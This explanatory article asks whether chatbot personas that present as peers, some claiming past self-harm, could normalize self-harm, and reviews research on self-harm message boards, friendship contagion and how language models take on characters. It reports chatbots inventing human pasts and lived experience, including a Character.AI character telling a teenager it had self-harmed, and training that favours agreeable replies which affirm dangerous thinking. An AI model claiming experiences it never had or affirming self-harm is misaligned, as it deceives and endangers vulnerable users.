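# Peer-like AI personas and the normalization of self-harm

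## Self-harm, normalization and chatbots that speak as peers

A peer-like AI persona is a chatbot character that speaks as its user's equal and implies or states that it has been through what the user is going through. Some companies offer such characters for friendship or role-play, and some users create one by asking a general assistant to talk like a friend. Some of these characters have claimed to have hurt themselves in the past. Researchers had already seen similar talk on internet forums whose members accepted or encouraged self-harm. Conversation on those forums could make self-harm seem ordinary, which researchers call normalization. The question is whether a chatbot that speaks as a fellow sufferer can also normalize self-harm.

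Anyone in distress while reading can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call 111 in the United Kingdom, or find a local crisis line through the international directory Find A Helpline.

### Self-harm and suicide

Self-harm is intentional self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the motive. *The Lancet Commission on self-harm* (Moran, Chandler and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this broad sense and treats self-harm as a behaviour with many causes, not a psychiatric diagnosis. Many studies use a narrower term, non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI), for deliberate injury to one's own body without intent to die, which excludes suicide attempts and self-poisoning.

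Researchers disagree about the narrower term, non-suicidal self-injury. Supporters expect it to encourage research on treatment. Opponents say that the line between suicidal and non-suicidal acts is arbitrary, and that busy clinics may turn away people whose self-harm is classed as non-suicidal. Moran and colleagues don't take a side, but they report that a person's intent changes over time and that even supposedly non-suicidal behaviour is associated with later suicide.

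Most people who self-harm do not die by suicide, though their risk is well above average. Beaudry, O'Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of mortality after emergency department presentation for self-harm*, followed 611,336 people in Wales who had visited an emergency department between the ages of 5 and 18, 14,007 of them for self-harm. In the first year after the visit, the suicide rate in the self-harm group was about 13 times the rate among the others, after adjusting for age and sex (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 38). The interval is wide because there were few suicides. Over the full follow-up (a median of nine years across the cohort), 114 of the 14,007 (0.8%) died from any cause. These figures cover only young people who reached a hospital, and most who self-harm never do.

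Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) is common among adolescents in the wider population. *Sex Differences in the Global Prevalence of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury in Adolescents* (Moloney, Amini and colleagues, 2024) pooled surveys of community samples from 17 countries and estimated a prevalence of 17.6% among 10-to-19-year-olds. The figure is rough because some surveys covered the past month and others a whole lifetime, and none came from Africa or South America.

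Young people who want help with self-harm usually turn to friends, family or the internet before seeing a professional, according to Moran and colleagues. So what friends and websites tell them about self-harm matters a good deal.

### Normalization, contagion and acceptance

Self-harm is normalized when it comes to seem an ordinary or acceptable way to cope. Much of the evidence for this comes from interviews. In *The influence of online images on self-harm* (2017), a study of people aged 16 to 24, some participants said that exchanges in online communities had made self-harm routine for them. Participants in *Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm* (2025) had seen online peer groups stop treating self-harm as serious, and some had begun to compare themselves with other members. The review *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*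 (2025) reports that self-harm had become a social norm in some adolescent groups.

Contagion differs from normalization in that it means an increase in one person's self-harm caused by exposure to another's. A person can come to see self-harm as ordinary without ever doing it, or copy a friend while still finding it strange. Contagion is also harder to establish, because a study has to show that the exposure caused the increase. *NSSI contagion in adolescent friendships* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one friend's self-injury predicts the other's three months later. The time order helps, but friends often resemble each other because of selection, meaning that people who are already alike, or already at risk, seek each other out. Selection is visible in the 2017 interviews, where most participants had self-harmed before they found an online community.

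The word "normalize" also has a benign use, which is easy to confuse with the one that worries researchers. A counsellor who tells a client that many people feel ashamed after self-harm is normalizing a feeling. Researchers worry about normalizing the act, which means treating self-harm as a reasonable response to feelings such as despair or anger. A counsellor can accept those feelings as real and understandable, and refuse to punish or despise the client for having self-harmed, without accepting the act.

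*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes how therapists who use dialectical behaviour therapy acknowledge the purpose that self-harm serves for a patient, such as communicating distress, while teaching other ways to achieve it. Skilled clinicians take a patient's pain seriously and also question the distorted beliefs that come with it.

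The separation is less secure outside the clinic. One woman in *Investigating How People Who Self-harm Evaluate Web-Based Lived Experience Stories* (2023) found it reassuring to meet others like herself online and thought nobody should feel ashamed of self-harm. But she also thought that constantly talking about it came close to encouraging it, and that people who did not want to stop would know where to go. Participants in *Perspectives from Young Australian Women with Lived Experience* (2025) also thought greater openness reduced stigma, but saw a danger in exposing many young people to the topic without education or support.

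There is some disagreement about whether acceptance should extend to self-harm itself as well as to the person. On the Lancet commission, professionals often regarded an end to self-harm as a central aim of care, whereas some contributors with personal experience regarded their own self-harm as a way of coping or as part of who they were. Those contributors' views about their own lives do not justify recommending self-harm to a distressed teenager, which is the concern with forums and chatbots.

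### How a chatbot comes to speak as someone

A persona is the character that a language model speaks as. It may be the default assistant or an invented figure with a name and a biography.

Developers begin by training a model to predict how a piece of text continues. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares the result to an extremely sophisticated autocomplete engine and says the training text includes conversations from internet forums. To predict the next post in a forum thread, a model needs some representation of the writer's style, aims and likely reactions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that models learn in this way to simulate many characters, both real and fictional.

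Developers then train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less so. According to Marks and colleagues, this selects and refines one character from the many already available. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains some odd behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, while running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. If the assistant character is built largely from human ones, it will include some details of human lives. Whether it also includes accounts of self-harm depends on what the training text contains.

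The last ingredient is the system prompt, a set of written instructions that whoever runs the chatbot can give the model before a conversation starts. The instructions may describe a persona's name, age, temperament and life history. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) writes the probability of a reply y as π_θ(y | x, c), where θ is the model's parameters, x is the user's question and c is the system prompt. Changing only c can make the same model reply like a sarcastic teenager instead of an assistant, and a trait that rarely appears under the default prompt may appear constantly under another. Companion chatbots, which companies offer for friendship, romance or role-play, rely heavily on such descriptions.

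A chatbot's persona can include a personal history that nobody wrote for it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the default assistant with 275 other roles in three openly available models. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that tracks how far the model is from the assistant role. When Qwen 3 32B was given the role of an economist and asked about its origins, its answer normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. After the researchers pushed the model away from the assistant along this direction, its answer as an economist gave São Paulo as its birthplace, and its answer as a software debugger included a human name and more than ten years of experience.

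Ordinary conversation can also move models some way from the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models tested stayed close to the assistant persona when the talk was about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations. Some of the largest shifts followed messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability. The study measured internal activity in models that were already behind the frontier when the paper appeared, and it did not count how often the models invented pasts for themselves. The results are still a reason to look closely at conversations with distressed users, who are also the most likely to bring up self-harm.

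### "I have been through this too"

In everyday speech, a peer is an equal, often someone of the same age. Mental health services use the word more narrowly, for a person with lived experience, meaning someone who has been through the condition or behaviour themselves. Peer support is the help such a person gives, with or without training and supervision.

A person who tells another "I have been through this too" is making a factual claim, and much of its value to the listener depends on its being true. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, examined online communities for people who care for relatives with dementia. Carers there answer one another with stories about their own parents and spouses. Research on such communities suggests that shared experience makes advice more credible and guilt or resentment easier to admit.

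A chatbot can generate the same sentence, but it has no body to injure and no adolescence to look back on, so the sentence cannot be true. Goel and colleagues call the product "synthetic lived experience". The problem is older than current chatbots and much wider than self-harm. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) had people rate about 900 short dialogues for whether a machine could truthfully take part in them. A machine could not, for example, truthfully say that a film made it cry. Raters judged 20 to 30% of utterances impossible for a machine in some of the datasets then commonly used to train dialogue systems. It made little difference whether they imagined a humanoid robot or a digital assistant.

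A novelist may write a character who used to self-harm, and what the character says about it is true within the novel. Role-play with a chatbot can work the same way when the user treats it as a story. But a user who confides in the character may be describing real distress, and may take the reply as real too.

### A scale of peer-likeness

Personas differ in how much they claim to share with the user. Those that claim the least have only a warm tone, acknowledging distress without saying anything about themselves. The next level is casual peer talk, the relaxed language of a friend of the same age. At the third level, the persona implies a shared experience, for instance by describing how it copes with a problem like the user's, and it counts as peer-like from this point on. The last level is a lived-experience claim, in which the persona says it has been through something itself, such as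 self-harm. According to a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, one of its characters claimed to have self-harmed in the past in a chat with a teenager, J.F.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) provides a basis for these distinctions by separating relationship-building, such as empathy and validation, from claims to inner states, a body or a personal history. A simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024, and other models labelled the replies. Relationship-building was the most frequent category in all four, but the models sometimes claimed personal experience too. In one sample exchange, the user mentions anxiety at parties and asks how the model handles discomfort, and the model recommends what it has "found helpful", including stepping outside for a few minutes.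 For most of the behaviours, more than half of first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-question test would miss them.

Asking a model to sound like a peer does not reliably make it talk about itself as much as a real peer does. Goel and colleagues gave such instructions to three fairly small models and compared their replies with those of human carers. Words such as "I" and "my" made up about 4.2% of the human replies, against 1.7% for Llama 3.1, 0.9% for MedGemma and 0.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the models' replies did, however, contain fabricated experience.

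A persona's place on the scale is separate from its attitude to the harmful behaviour. *Collective Voice* (2025) describes RecoveryTeller, a chatbot designed to support recovery, with the persona of someone who had recovered from an eating disorder. Participants in a field study said that it resonated emotionally and helped them make sense of their experience, but they also had doubts about how far to trust it. Conversely, a persona that claims no past could still approve of self-harm in a kind tone.

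### What a "yes" would require

An AI persona could repeat what happened on the forums only if its messages, like those on the forums, treated self-harm as routine, approved of it, made it an identity or a contest, passed on techniques, or steered the user away from help. Claiming a history of self-harm can lead to such messages, but a persona can make that claim without sending them.

The messages would also have to have the same effect on people, so that users came to see self-harm as more ordinary, or self-harmed more, than they would have without the chatbot. A higher rate of self-harm among users of such characters would not be enough to show this, because people already at risk may be the ones who seek the characters out.

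How much we can infer from a resemblance in wording depends on how much the forums themselves changed their members, and chatbots also differ from forums. A forum's size suggests to a newcomer that self-harm is common, an effect that a chatbot lacks as a single voice. But a chatbot replies at any hour and in private, with no other member present to object. Saltz and Leibowicz add that training on human ratings favours agreeable replies, which may affirm dangerous thinking. An assistant that never posed as a peer could also do this harm, so such a case would be evidence about agreeable chatbots in general and have little bearing on whether a claimed shared past makes self-harm seem normal.

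## How self-harm became ordinary on message boards

A message board is a website where registered members start discussions, called threads, and others reply in writing, with the posts kept for later readers. Boards about self-harm multiplied around the year 2000. Whitlock, Powers and Eckenrode (2006), in *The Virtual Cutting Edge*, found 406 of them using five search engines. On one service that kept records, users started one self-harm board in 1998 and 26 in 2000.

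*The beauty of blood?* (Gradin Franzén and Gottzén, 2011) cites the sociologists Adler and Adler, who divided communities into those that opposed self-harm, those that favoured it, and ambivalent ones where members who wanted to stop wrote alongside members who did not. Self-harm could be normalized even on boards that did not favour it. Researchers found signs of this on SharpTalk, a forum that a research team had set up for support and learning.

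### What members wrote about

Whitlock's team carried out the largest of the early analyses. Over two months, coders read 3,219 posts on popular boards and recorded which of 70 themes each post touched on. (The number of boards is ten in the paper's method section and six in its results.) The most common kind of post, at 28.3%, offered support to another member, such as a welcome or a suggestion to breathe slowly. Another 19.5% discussed what had set off an episode of self-harm, most often a conflict with someone important to the writer. Concealment was discussed in 9.1%, and about half of those posts expressed anxiety about being found out. Posts requesting or sharing techniques made up 6.2%.

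The team preferred lightly moderated boards, because stricter moderators would have removed some of the material it wanted to study. The percentages therefore describe fairly permissive boards of the mid-2000s.

Counts like these show what members talked about but not how they answered one another, so researchers read smaller numbers of posts closely. Rodham, Gavin and Miles (2007) analysed 65 posts from a self-harm message board. Users regarded it as an important source of support. But when someone described harming themselves, the replies tended to play down the severity and treat the behaviour as normal, according to a summary in *A Systematic Review of Social Media Use* (Dyson, Hartling and colleagues, 2016).

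*Building an online community to encourage communication and collaborative learning* (Owens, Sharkey and colleagues) describes SharpTalk, an online forum meant to bring young people who self-harm together with health professionals. Seventy-seven young people took part, 95% of them female. The professionals did not take an active part, citing a lack of confidence, their workload and worries about their duty of care, so the young people talked mostly to one another, with the researchers as moderators. *Problem presentation and responses on an online forum for young people* (Smithson, Sharkey and colleagues, 2011) then examined how members presented their problems and what others replied.

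In Sweden, Gradin Franzén and Gottzén spent two months in 2007 observing what was then the country's largest and most active site connected with self-harm. They also followed eight of its members onto their blogs and home pages. Six of the eight presented themselves as female, and six gave ages between 15 and 27. The site described itself as a place for people with suicidal thoughts and other problems, but self-harm was a constant topic. Members sometimes presented self-harm as a legitimate response to distress and the people who did it as unusually strong and perceptive, but at other times they treated it as shameful and a sign of illness. The same person could switch between these views within a single post.

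### How a thread normalizes self-harm

None of these studies follows one thread from beginning to end, but their findings fit together as a sequence. Suppose a newcomer writes that she has hurt herself again and has told nobody. Other members will probably reply kindly, welcoming her and telling her they have done the same. This may be the first time anyone has responded to her self-harm without alarm or disgust.

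People who reply to a post about self-harm can accept the poster's distress without accepting the act. On the board that Rodham's team studied, they often accepted both, by suggesting that what the poster had done was not very serious. The poster then learns that people on the board regard self-harm as a normal part of life.

Message board members also give advice, sometimes without being asked. On SharpTalk, members spoke of self-harm as a routine activity and suggested ways to be "safe". Such advice assumes that the person will self-harm again. Daine, Hawton and colleagues (2013) note in *The Power of the Web* that safety and empathy were central themes in this talk, while preventing or reducing self-harm was not.

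Advice about safety is hard to judge. Dyson and colleagues count advice on reducing harm among the benefits of online groups, and someone who cannot yet stop may need it. In a second study by Whitlock and colleagues, members who asked how to reduce harm were also somewhat more likely to ask how to stop. The advice becomes normalizing when nobody in the thread mentions stopping, telling a doctor, or anything else to do on a bad day, because self-harm then remains the expected response.

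Dyson and colleagues report that members who received advice often acknowledged it and then rejected it, possibly because a problem with an easy solution would have looked less real. On the Swedish site, members believed that only "real" problems entitled a person to self-harm. They despised anyone who seemed to do it for attention and called such people "posers".

One exchange in the Swedish study shows how a member could pass this test. A 17-year-old asked a 15-year-old why she posted pictures of her injuries, and whether she wanted sympathy. The younger girl answered that she found them ugly and wanted to put other people off. The 17-year-old was satisfied and told her she was no poser. Other members established their credentials by describing their diagnoses, their years in psychiatric care or the medicines that had failed them.

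According to Gradin Franzén and Gottzén, members of the site needed to both praise and condemn self-harm. Someone who only praised it seemed inauthentic, and someone who only condemned it did not belong. Condemning self-harm could therefore help a person belong to a group that accepted it, so a warning against self-harm inside a post is weak evidence that the post as a whole discourages it.

This arrangement gives standing to those who suffer most, and it may make recovery harder because a member who gets better loses some of the evidence that earned her a place. Whitlock and colleagues raise a related worry, that a young person may find it hard to stop self-harming if that also means leaving the people who support her.

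Self-harm message boards have readers who never post. On four of the ten boards whose membership Whitlock's team examined, more than half of the registered members had never posted. A reply that comforts one person also shows these readers how the group responds to self-harm.

### Six signs of normalization

Six features of this talk recur across the studies and allow the boards to be compared with other settings. Of the six, competition is the least documented in studies of written posts, which invite less comparison than photographs do. The best evidence for competition comes from *The influence of online images on self-harm*, which reports interviews with 21 young people in Wales. Nearly three quarters of them said that images were their main reason for using the internet in connection with self-harm. Some compared their own injuries with those in the pictures and felt that theirs fell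 short. A 16-year-old who had posted a picture received replies that belittled it.

| Sign | What members do | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine talk | Mention self-harm as an everyday event and play down its seriousness | SharpTalk, studied by Smithson and colleagues; the board studied by Rodham's team |
| Approval of the act | Present self-harm as a legitimate or admirable response to distress | The Swedish site studied by Gradin Franzén and Gottzén |
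| Shared identity | Treat people who self-harm as a distinct group with more strength or insight than outsiders | The same Swedish site |
| Competition | Measure their injuries or suffering against those of others | The interviews in *The influence of online images on self-harm* |
| Exchange of techniques | Ask for or pass on ways of self-harming | 6.2% of the posts read by Whitlock and colleagues |
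| Secrecy or discouragement of help | Discuss how to keep self-harm hidden, or argue against telling someone or having treatment | Concealment in 9.1% of the same posts; hostility to therapy in 43 posts |

Each of these signs has a harmless form. In 120 posts in Whitlock's sample, writers said how long they had gone without self-harm. These posts are everyday talk about self-harm among people who share an identity, but the writers are trying to stop. Recovery groups also have a shared identity, and a teenager can worry about her parents finding out without telling anyone else to keep quiet. A single sign in a single post is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger when several signs appear together and no one objects.

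The second study by Whitlock and colleagues offers some evidence on whether the signs occur together. The team chose 60 frequent posters who gave their ages as 13 to 22, coded 50 posts from each, and calculated how 17 kinds of talk were correlated. People who shared techniques were more likely to discourage others from telling anyone about their self-harm, but the correlation was modest (0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1). Seventeen kinds of talk make 136 pairs, so chance alone could be expected to produce one or two correlations this strong. Discouraging disclosure was also correlated with asking for advice on how to stop (0.31), so at least some of the people who advised secrecy were trying to give up self-harm themselves.

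Approval is easier to find on other kinds of site. *Correction* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2018) summarizes a content analysis of 71 self-harm websites, 92% of which presented self-harm as a workable way of coping. In a study of 22,311 comments on self-harm videos, commenters often expressed admiration for the video, its message or the person who had uploaded it. Fewer than 3% of the comments encouraged or mentioned recovery.

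### What members gained

Members had good reasons to use the boards. *Online discussion forums for young people who self-harm* (2011) reports a survey of SharpTalk's 77 users, 47 of whom responded. They said it was easier to talk about self-harm with strangers than with people close to them, and that they had learned more about mental health from forums than from information sites.

Baker and Fortune (2008) interviewed ten forum users, who described a community that understood them. Dyson and colleagues explain that members could take pride in two roles, as someone who was understood and cared for and as someone who understood and helped others. People who came for support often went on to give it, which made them feel useful. Some interviewees went to a forum as an alternative to harming themselves.

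Group loyalty could also work against self-harm. *Membership and boundary maintenance on an online self-harm forum*, another paper on SharpTalk, by Smithson, Sharkey and colleagues, examined how newcomers became accepted members. Although self-harm sounded routine on the forum, the paper found that users felt obliged not to let the others down by harming themselves. *Supportive interchanges and face-work as ‘protective talk’*, by Sharkey, Smithson and colleagues, found that members treated one another gently, using hedges and disclaimers that made advice easier to hear.

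Some posts on the boards supported professional help. Of the 229 posts about treatment that Whitlock's team found, 44.1% were positive about therapy and 18.7% were negative. In the study of 60 posters, the strongest correlation (0.53) was between offering support and suggesting formal treatment.

Some members believed that the boards had changed their behaviour for the better. Murray and Fox (2006) surveyed 102 members of a self-harm discussion group. According to Dyson and colleagues, 41.8% said that membership had reduced their self-harm and 11.0% said that it had made things worse. In a later survey of 329 users of self-harm websites, many also reported benefits, while fewer reported that their self-harm had worsened.

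These surveys may overstate the benefits, because people who found a group helpful are more likely to still be there to answer a researcher's questionnaire, while those who were upset by it may have left. A small Israeli study of 20 forum users measured distress over time. Those who were more active early on had less distress later, but the users as a whole did not improve over three months. Activity may have helped, or people who were already coping better may have found it easier to take part.

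The same replies could comfort a person and also harm her. Someone who has felt alone with self-harm has a strong reason to value the group that ended her isolation, and so to adopt its view of what is normal. A board that offered no comfort would probably have had little influence.

### How the reviews weighed harm and benefit

Three systematic reviews tried to weigh the benefits against the harms. Daine and colleagues searched for studies up to the end of 2011 and found 14 of people under 25. Nine reported positive influences and twelve reported negative ones, with some reporting both. Seven of the nine positive studies were about forums. Most of the negative studies were quantitative, and several dealt with heavy internet use or cyberbullying, which have little to do with how people on a message board talk about self-harm.

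Dyson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, nearly three quarters of which examined discussion forums. They found support and a sense of community in many of them, along with talk that normalized self-harm or offered sympathy without suggesting other ways to cope. None of the studies followed users over time to measure how social media affected their self-harm.

The largest of the three, by Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2017), covered 46 independent studies. It classed the internet's influence as positive in 11, negative in 18 and mixed in 17, a tally that on its face leans towards harm.

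The corrected list of studies that Marchant and colleagues published in 2018 contains 14 articles on forums, of which nine are rated positive, five mixed and none negative. The negative ratings come mainly from research on internet addiction, general internet use and social media. The forum evidence is thinner than it looks, because five of the nine positive articles describe the same forum, SharpTalk, which had 77 users.

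The ratings depend on what a reviewer counts. Marchant's team rated Whitlock's analysis of posts as positive because support was the most common kind of exchange. Daine's team listed the same study's findings on concealment and techniques under negative influences. Whitlock and colleagues concluded that the boards provided essential support but might also expose vulnerable teenagers to a subculture that encouraged self-harm. Marchant's team also rated the SharpTalk study of problems and replies as positive, although Dyson and colleagues cite it as an example of normalization.

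Marchant and colleagues could also classify a study as showing negative "influence" because a site encouraged self-harm or carried information about methods, even if nobody had measured an effect on the site's readers. A count of such studies is a reasonable guide to what young people may encounter online, but it doesn't show how many of them came to harm as a result.

### What posts can and cannot show

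Researchers can read posts to count how often members bring up concealment, see whether anyone challenges a dangerous suggestion, and check whether two kinds of message tend to come from the same people. Because they read the conversation itself, they don't have to rely on what members remember years later. On this evidence, we can be fairly confident that members of some boards treated self-harm as routine.

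It is unclear whether the boards made anyone self-harm more. The writers were anonymous, and researchers could not verify their ages or what they did after logging off. The data also did not include readers who never posted. Boards with many severe cases may have attracted people who were already self-harming severely, rather than making their self-harm worse.

How often a topic comes up is also a poor measure of its effect. In Whitlock's sample, supportive posts outnumbered posts about techniques by more than four to one, but one dangerous suggestion might affect a reader more than several kind remarks. The kind remarks might also matter more, if most readers ignored the suggestions and came back for the kindness.

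Moderation also complicates the analysis, because posts that moderators delete are missing from it. Daine and colleagues criticize the SharpTalk papers because their researchers moderated the forum they were studying, did not define which posts they would remove as "triggering", and did not discuss how their own presence might have affected the conversation.

Interviews give more direct evidence of behaviour because people can describe what happened to them. Several participants in the Welsh interviews said that online communities had made their self-harm worse. Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they are recollections from a small group. The researchers' advertisement appeared on 41,988 Facebook accounts, 744 people clicked on it, and 21 took part. Earlier research had also concentrated on adolescents, according to *Motivations and deterrents for posting and responding*, a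 survey of 194 people in the United Kingdom aged from 16 to over 65.

The Swedish study suggests another reason to read these posts with care. If members had to prove their suffering was real, they had a motive to describe it as convincingly as possible, and perhaps to leave out the days when they were well. A researcher who treats such posts as a record of how often and how badly people hurt themselves could overestimate both. So could other members, who have only the posts from which to judge what is normal.

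## Whether self-harm spreads between friends and through online exposure

Many people who join self-harm message boards have already hurt themselves, so it is hard to tell from their posts what effect the boards had. Schools are a better place to study contagion because researchers can ask a whole year group to name their friends, then ask those friends about their own self-harm.

In *Peer-friendship Networks and Self-harm among Adolescents from Inner-city Schools*, Crudgington, Blakey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,203 pupils aged 11 to 14 at nine London schools. Each pupil named up to five friends in the same year group. About 14% of the pupils said they had at some time tried to hurt themselves. The odds of self-harm (the number of pupils who had self-harmed divided by the number who had not) were 1.63 times as high among pupils with at least one friend who reported self-harm as among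 pupils with none (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.13). The odds ratio was 1.32 for pupils with exactly one such friend and 3.72 for those with three or more.

Either contagion or selection would produce this pattern. Pupils were surveyed only once and asked whether they had ever self-harmed, so some may have done so before they met the friends they named.

### How selection can look like influence

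An invented example shows how strong an association between friends' self-harm selection can produce by itself. Imagine 10,000 pupils, each with one close friend, where nobody's self-harm affects anybody else's. Half of the pupils are distressed. Self-harm occurs in 20% of the distressed pupils and 4% of the rest, or 12% overall. Friends tend to be alike, so in 80% of friendships either both pupils are distressed or neither is.

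In this school, 1,200 pupils have a friend who self-harms. Of those friends, 1,000 are distressed and 200 are not. Since four in five pupils match their friend on whether they are distressed, 840 of the 1,200 pupils are distressed (800 with a distressed friend and 40 with a friend who is not). If 20% of these 840 self-harm, and 4% of the other 360, the total is about 182 pupils, or 15.2%. Among the 8,800 pupils whose friend does not self-harm, 47% are distressed and 11.6% self-harm.

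Rates of 15.2% and 11.6% give an odds ratio of about 1.37, slightly higher than the London figure for pupils with one friend who had self-harmed. The percentages are made up, so the calculation isn't evidence that London friendships work the same way. But an ordinary degree of similarity between friends is enough to produce an association of that size. Selection would also make a pupil's odds of self-harm rise with the number of friends who self-harm, because each such friend is a further sign that the pupil is distressed.

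Following the pupils over time does not by itself remove the false signal. Suppose researchers return to the imaginary school three months later, when the same pupils are distressed and the rates of self-harm are unchanged, and look only at pupils who had not self-harmed on the first visit. Those whose friend had self-harmed are still more likely to be distressed, and 14.6% of them now self-harm, compared with 10.8% of the others. The friend's self-harm came first and predicts the pupil's, even though it had no effect. To remove the false signal, the researchers would have to measure distress well and compare pupils who were equally distressed.

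### The Chinese friendship pairs

Ke and colleagues ran a two-visit study of this kind at a junior high school in Yuxi, China, in September and December 2022. Pupils listed their five closest friends in order. The team then paired pupils who had named each other, starting with those who were each other's first choice. This gave 163 pairs, or 326 pupils, with an average age of 13.5.

The team used an actor-partner interdependence model, a statistical method for people who come in pairs. Its central part can be written as:

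pupil's later NSSI = a × pupil's own earlier NSSI + b × friend's earlier NSSI + everything else

The first coefficient, a, measures how far self-injury persists in the same person, and the second, b, estimates contagion. The model calculates both for the two members of a pair at once and adjusts for how similar they were at the start. Ke and colleagues report standardized coefficients (β), so their sizes can be compared. The coefficient was 0.55 for a pupil's own earlier self-injury and 0.13 for the friend's, which was statistically significant. A friend's self-injury therefore predicted a pupil's own three months later, but much less strongly than the pupil's own earlier self-injury did.

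The smaller coefficient is based on very few people. Only 32 of the 326 pupils reported self-injury on the first visit, and 46 on the second. Each pupil has exactly one partner in the data, so only 32 had a friend who had recently self-injured, and different answers from a few of them could have changed the result. The evidence is also weaker when the team uses a severity score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The simple correlation between a friend's earlier score and a pupil's later one was 0.126, which was not significant.

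The team invited 1,358 pupils, of whom 1,074 took part and 774 returned for the second survey. The final pairs include only 24% of those invited. The analysis excluded pupils whom no friend named in return, and they may differ from the rest in ways that affect the results. In London, Crudgington and colleagues found that the odds of self-harm were 1.86 times as high among pupils with at most one friend in their year group as among other pupils.

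The researchers also assumed, without checking, that close friends would know about each other's self-injury. If a friend kept it secret, the pupil could not have copied it, and something else must explain any link between their self-injury.

### Self-esteem as a route or a shared cause

Ke and colleagues proposed that a friend's self-injury lowers a pupil's self-esteem, which in turn makes the pupil more likely to self-injure. For instance, pupils might compare themselves with a friend who thinks badly of herself and come to think badly of themselves too. Consistent with this, a friend's self-injury was associated with lower self-esteem in the pupil (β = −0.19), and lower self-esteem predicted more self-injury later (β = −0.18). Once self-esteem was in the model, the direct path from the friend's self-injury to the pupil's fell to −0.05 and was no longer significant.

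The same figures also fit selection. The team measured self-esteem and the friends' self-injury at the same time, on the first visit, so nobody can tell which came first. Pupils with low self-esteem may have made friends with each other, in which case self-esteem would play the same role as distress in the imaginary school. The fall from 0.13 to −0.05 is also hard to interpret because the team changed its measure between the two models, from whether a pupil had self-injured to how severely.

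The link through self-esteem appeared only among pupils who had trouble identifying their feelings, had little compassion for themselves, or became very upset at other people's pain. In each of these groups, the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. These traits might plausibly indicate which pupils are most open to influence, but the study had too few cases to confirm this.

### What other studies of friends found

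Depression could explain why two friends both self-injure. Earlier research followed 377 adolescents from the community for a year and, for 18 months, 140 who had been psychiatric inpatients. In the community group, best friends reported their own self-injury, while the former inpatients described their friends' behaviour themselves. In both groups, friends' self-injury predicted an increase in girls' own self-injury but not in boys', even after the researchers controlled for depressive symptoms.

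The Chinese result is mostly about girls too, who made up 28 of the 32 pupils reporting self-injury on the first visit. Crudgington and colleagues, who had a much larger sample but no follow-up, found no clear difference between the sexes.

Influence and selection can both operate in the same friendships. Among the former inpatients, the relationship also ran the other way, with those who self-injured more coming to see their friends as more depressed or self-destructive. They may have moved towards friends like themselves, or begun to notice problems their existing friends already had.

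A more recent study found less sign of contagion, though it measured suicide risk instead of self-injury. *Direct Socialization of Suicide Risk in Adolescent Friendships* (Long, Walter and colleagues, 2026) followed 93 pairs of friends from rural New England for six months and questioned them three times. Friends had similar levels of suicide risk at the start, with a correlation of 0.52, but in the sample as a whole, one friend's risk did not predict a later change in the other's.

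The exception was among 42 adolescents who had self-injured in the past year. Their suicide risk at three months predicted an increase in their friends' risk at six months. This effect did not appear between the start of the study and three months. Nor did the friends' risk predict an increase in the risk of the adolescents who had self-injured, although Long's team had expected those adolescents to be especially open to influence. The result needs repeating because the subgroup was so small. The study could also have missed small effects in the full sample. The team tried to estimate the spread of self-injury in the same model, but the calculation failed, probably because there were too few participants.

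### An experiment with an imagined friend

An experiment can avoid selection effects by changing what people encounter and measuring the same people before and after. Pitman, Lowther and colleagues (2023) did this in *The influence of peer non-suicidal self-harm* with 97 people in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 25, who had self-harmed in the previous five years. They excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts in the past month.

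Each participant gave the first names of three friends. They then read a short story in which one of these friends told them about a difficult time and about coping with it through self-harm. The story gave no details, and the friend was not suicidal. A second story was the same but used another friend's name. After each story, participants rated on a ten-point scale how sure they were that they could control any wish to harm themselves.

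Their confidence fell by an average of 0.61 points (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.91). People who were more easily influenced by their peers in general did not show a larger fall. After the third story, in which a friend was coping with the help of an app for anxious thoughts, confidence rose to a level not significantly different from where it had started. Everyone read this story last, so some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time.

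The experiment is the best evidence here that hearing about a friend's self-harm has an effect of its own. The effect was small compared with the two-point change the team had planned its sample to detect. Pitman and colleagues note that any upsetting news about a friend might have had the same result, because the experiment had no comparison story about, say, a failed exam. The study measured confidence rather than self-harm, and a person may feel less in control for a few minutes without harming themselves.

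Friends probably influence each other's self-harm to some extent, especially when they are already vulnerable. Pitman and colleagues mention research that found clusters of self-harm in psychiatric units but not in schools, which would fit this. None of the studies supports the stronger claim that knowing someone who self-harms is likely to make an otherwise untroubled teenager do it.

### What people say online content did to them

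People can see a lot of self-harm by strangers online. Robinson, La Sala and colleagues (2025), in *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, surveyed 3,549 people aged 15 and over in early 2024. Just over half had seen content about self-harm or suicide on social media. Of those who had, 63.3% said it worsened their mood and 3.2% said it improved their mood.

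The survey then asked people with a history of self-harm whether they had ever harmed themselves as a result of what they saw. Of the 556 people eligible for the question, 91 said yes. The team reports this as 16.9%, which probably leaves out some who preferred not to answer. The odds of a yes were about four times as high among those aged 15 to 25 as among older adults.

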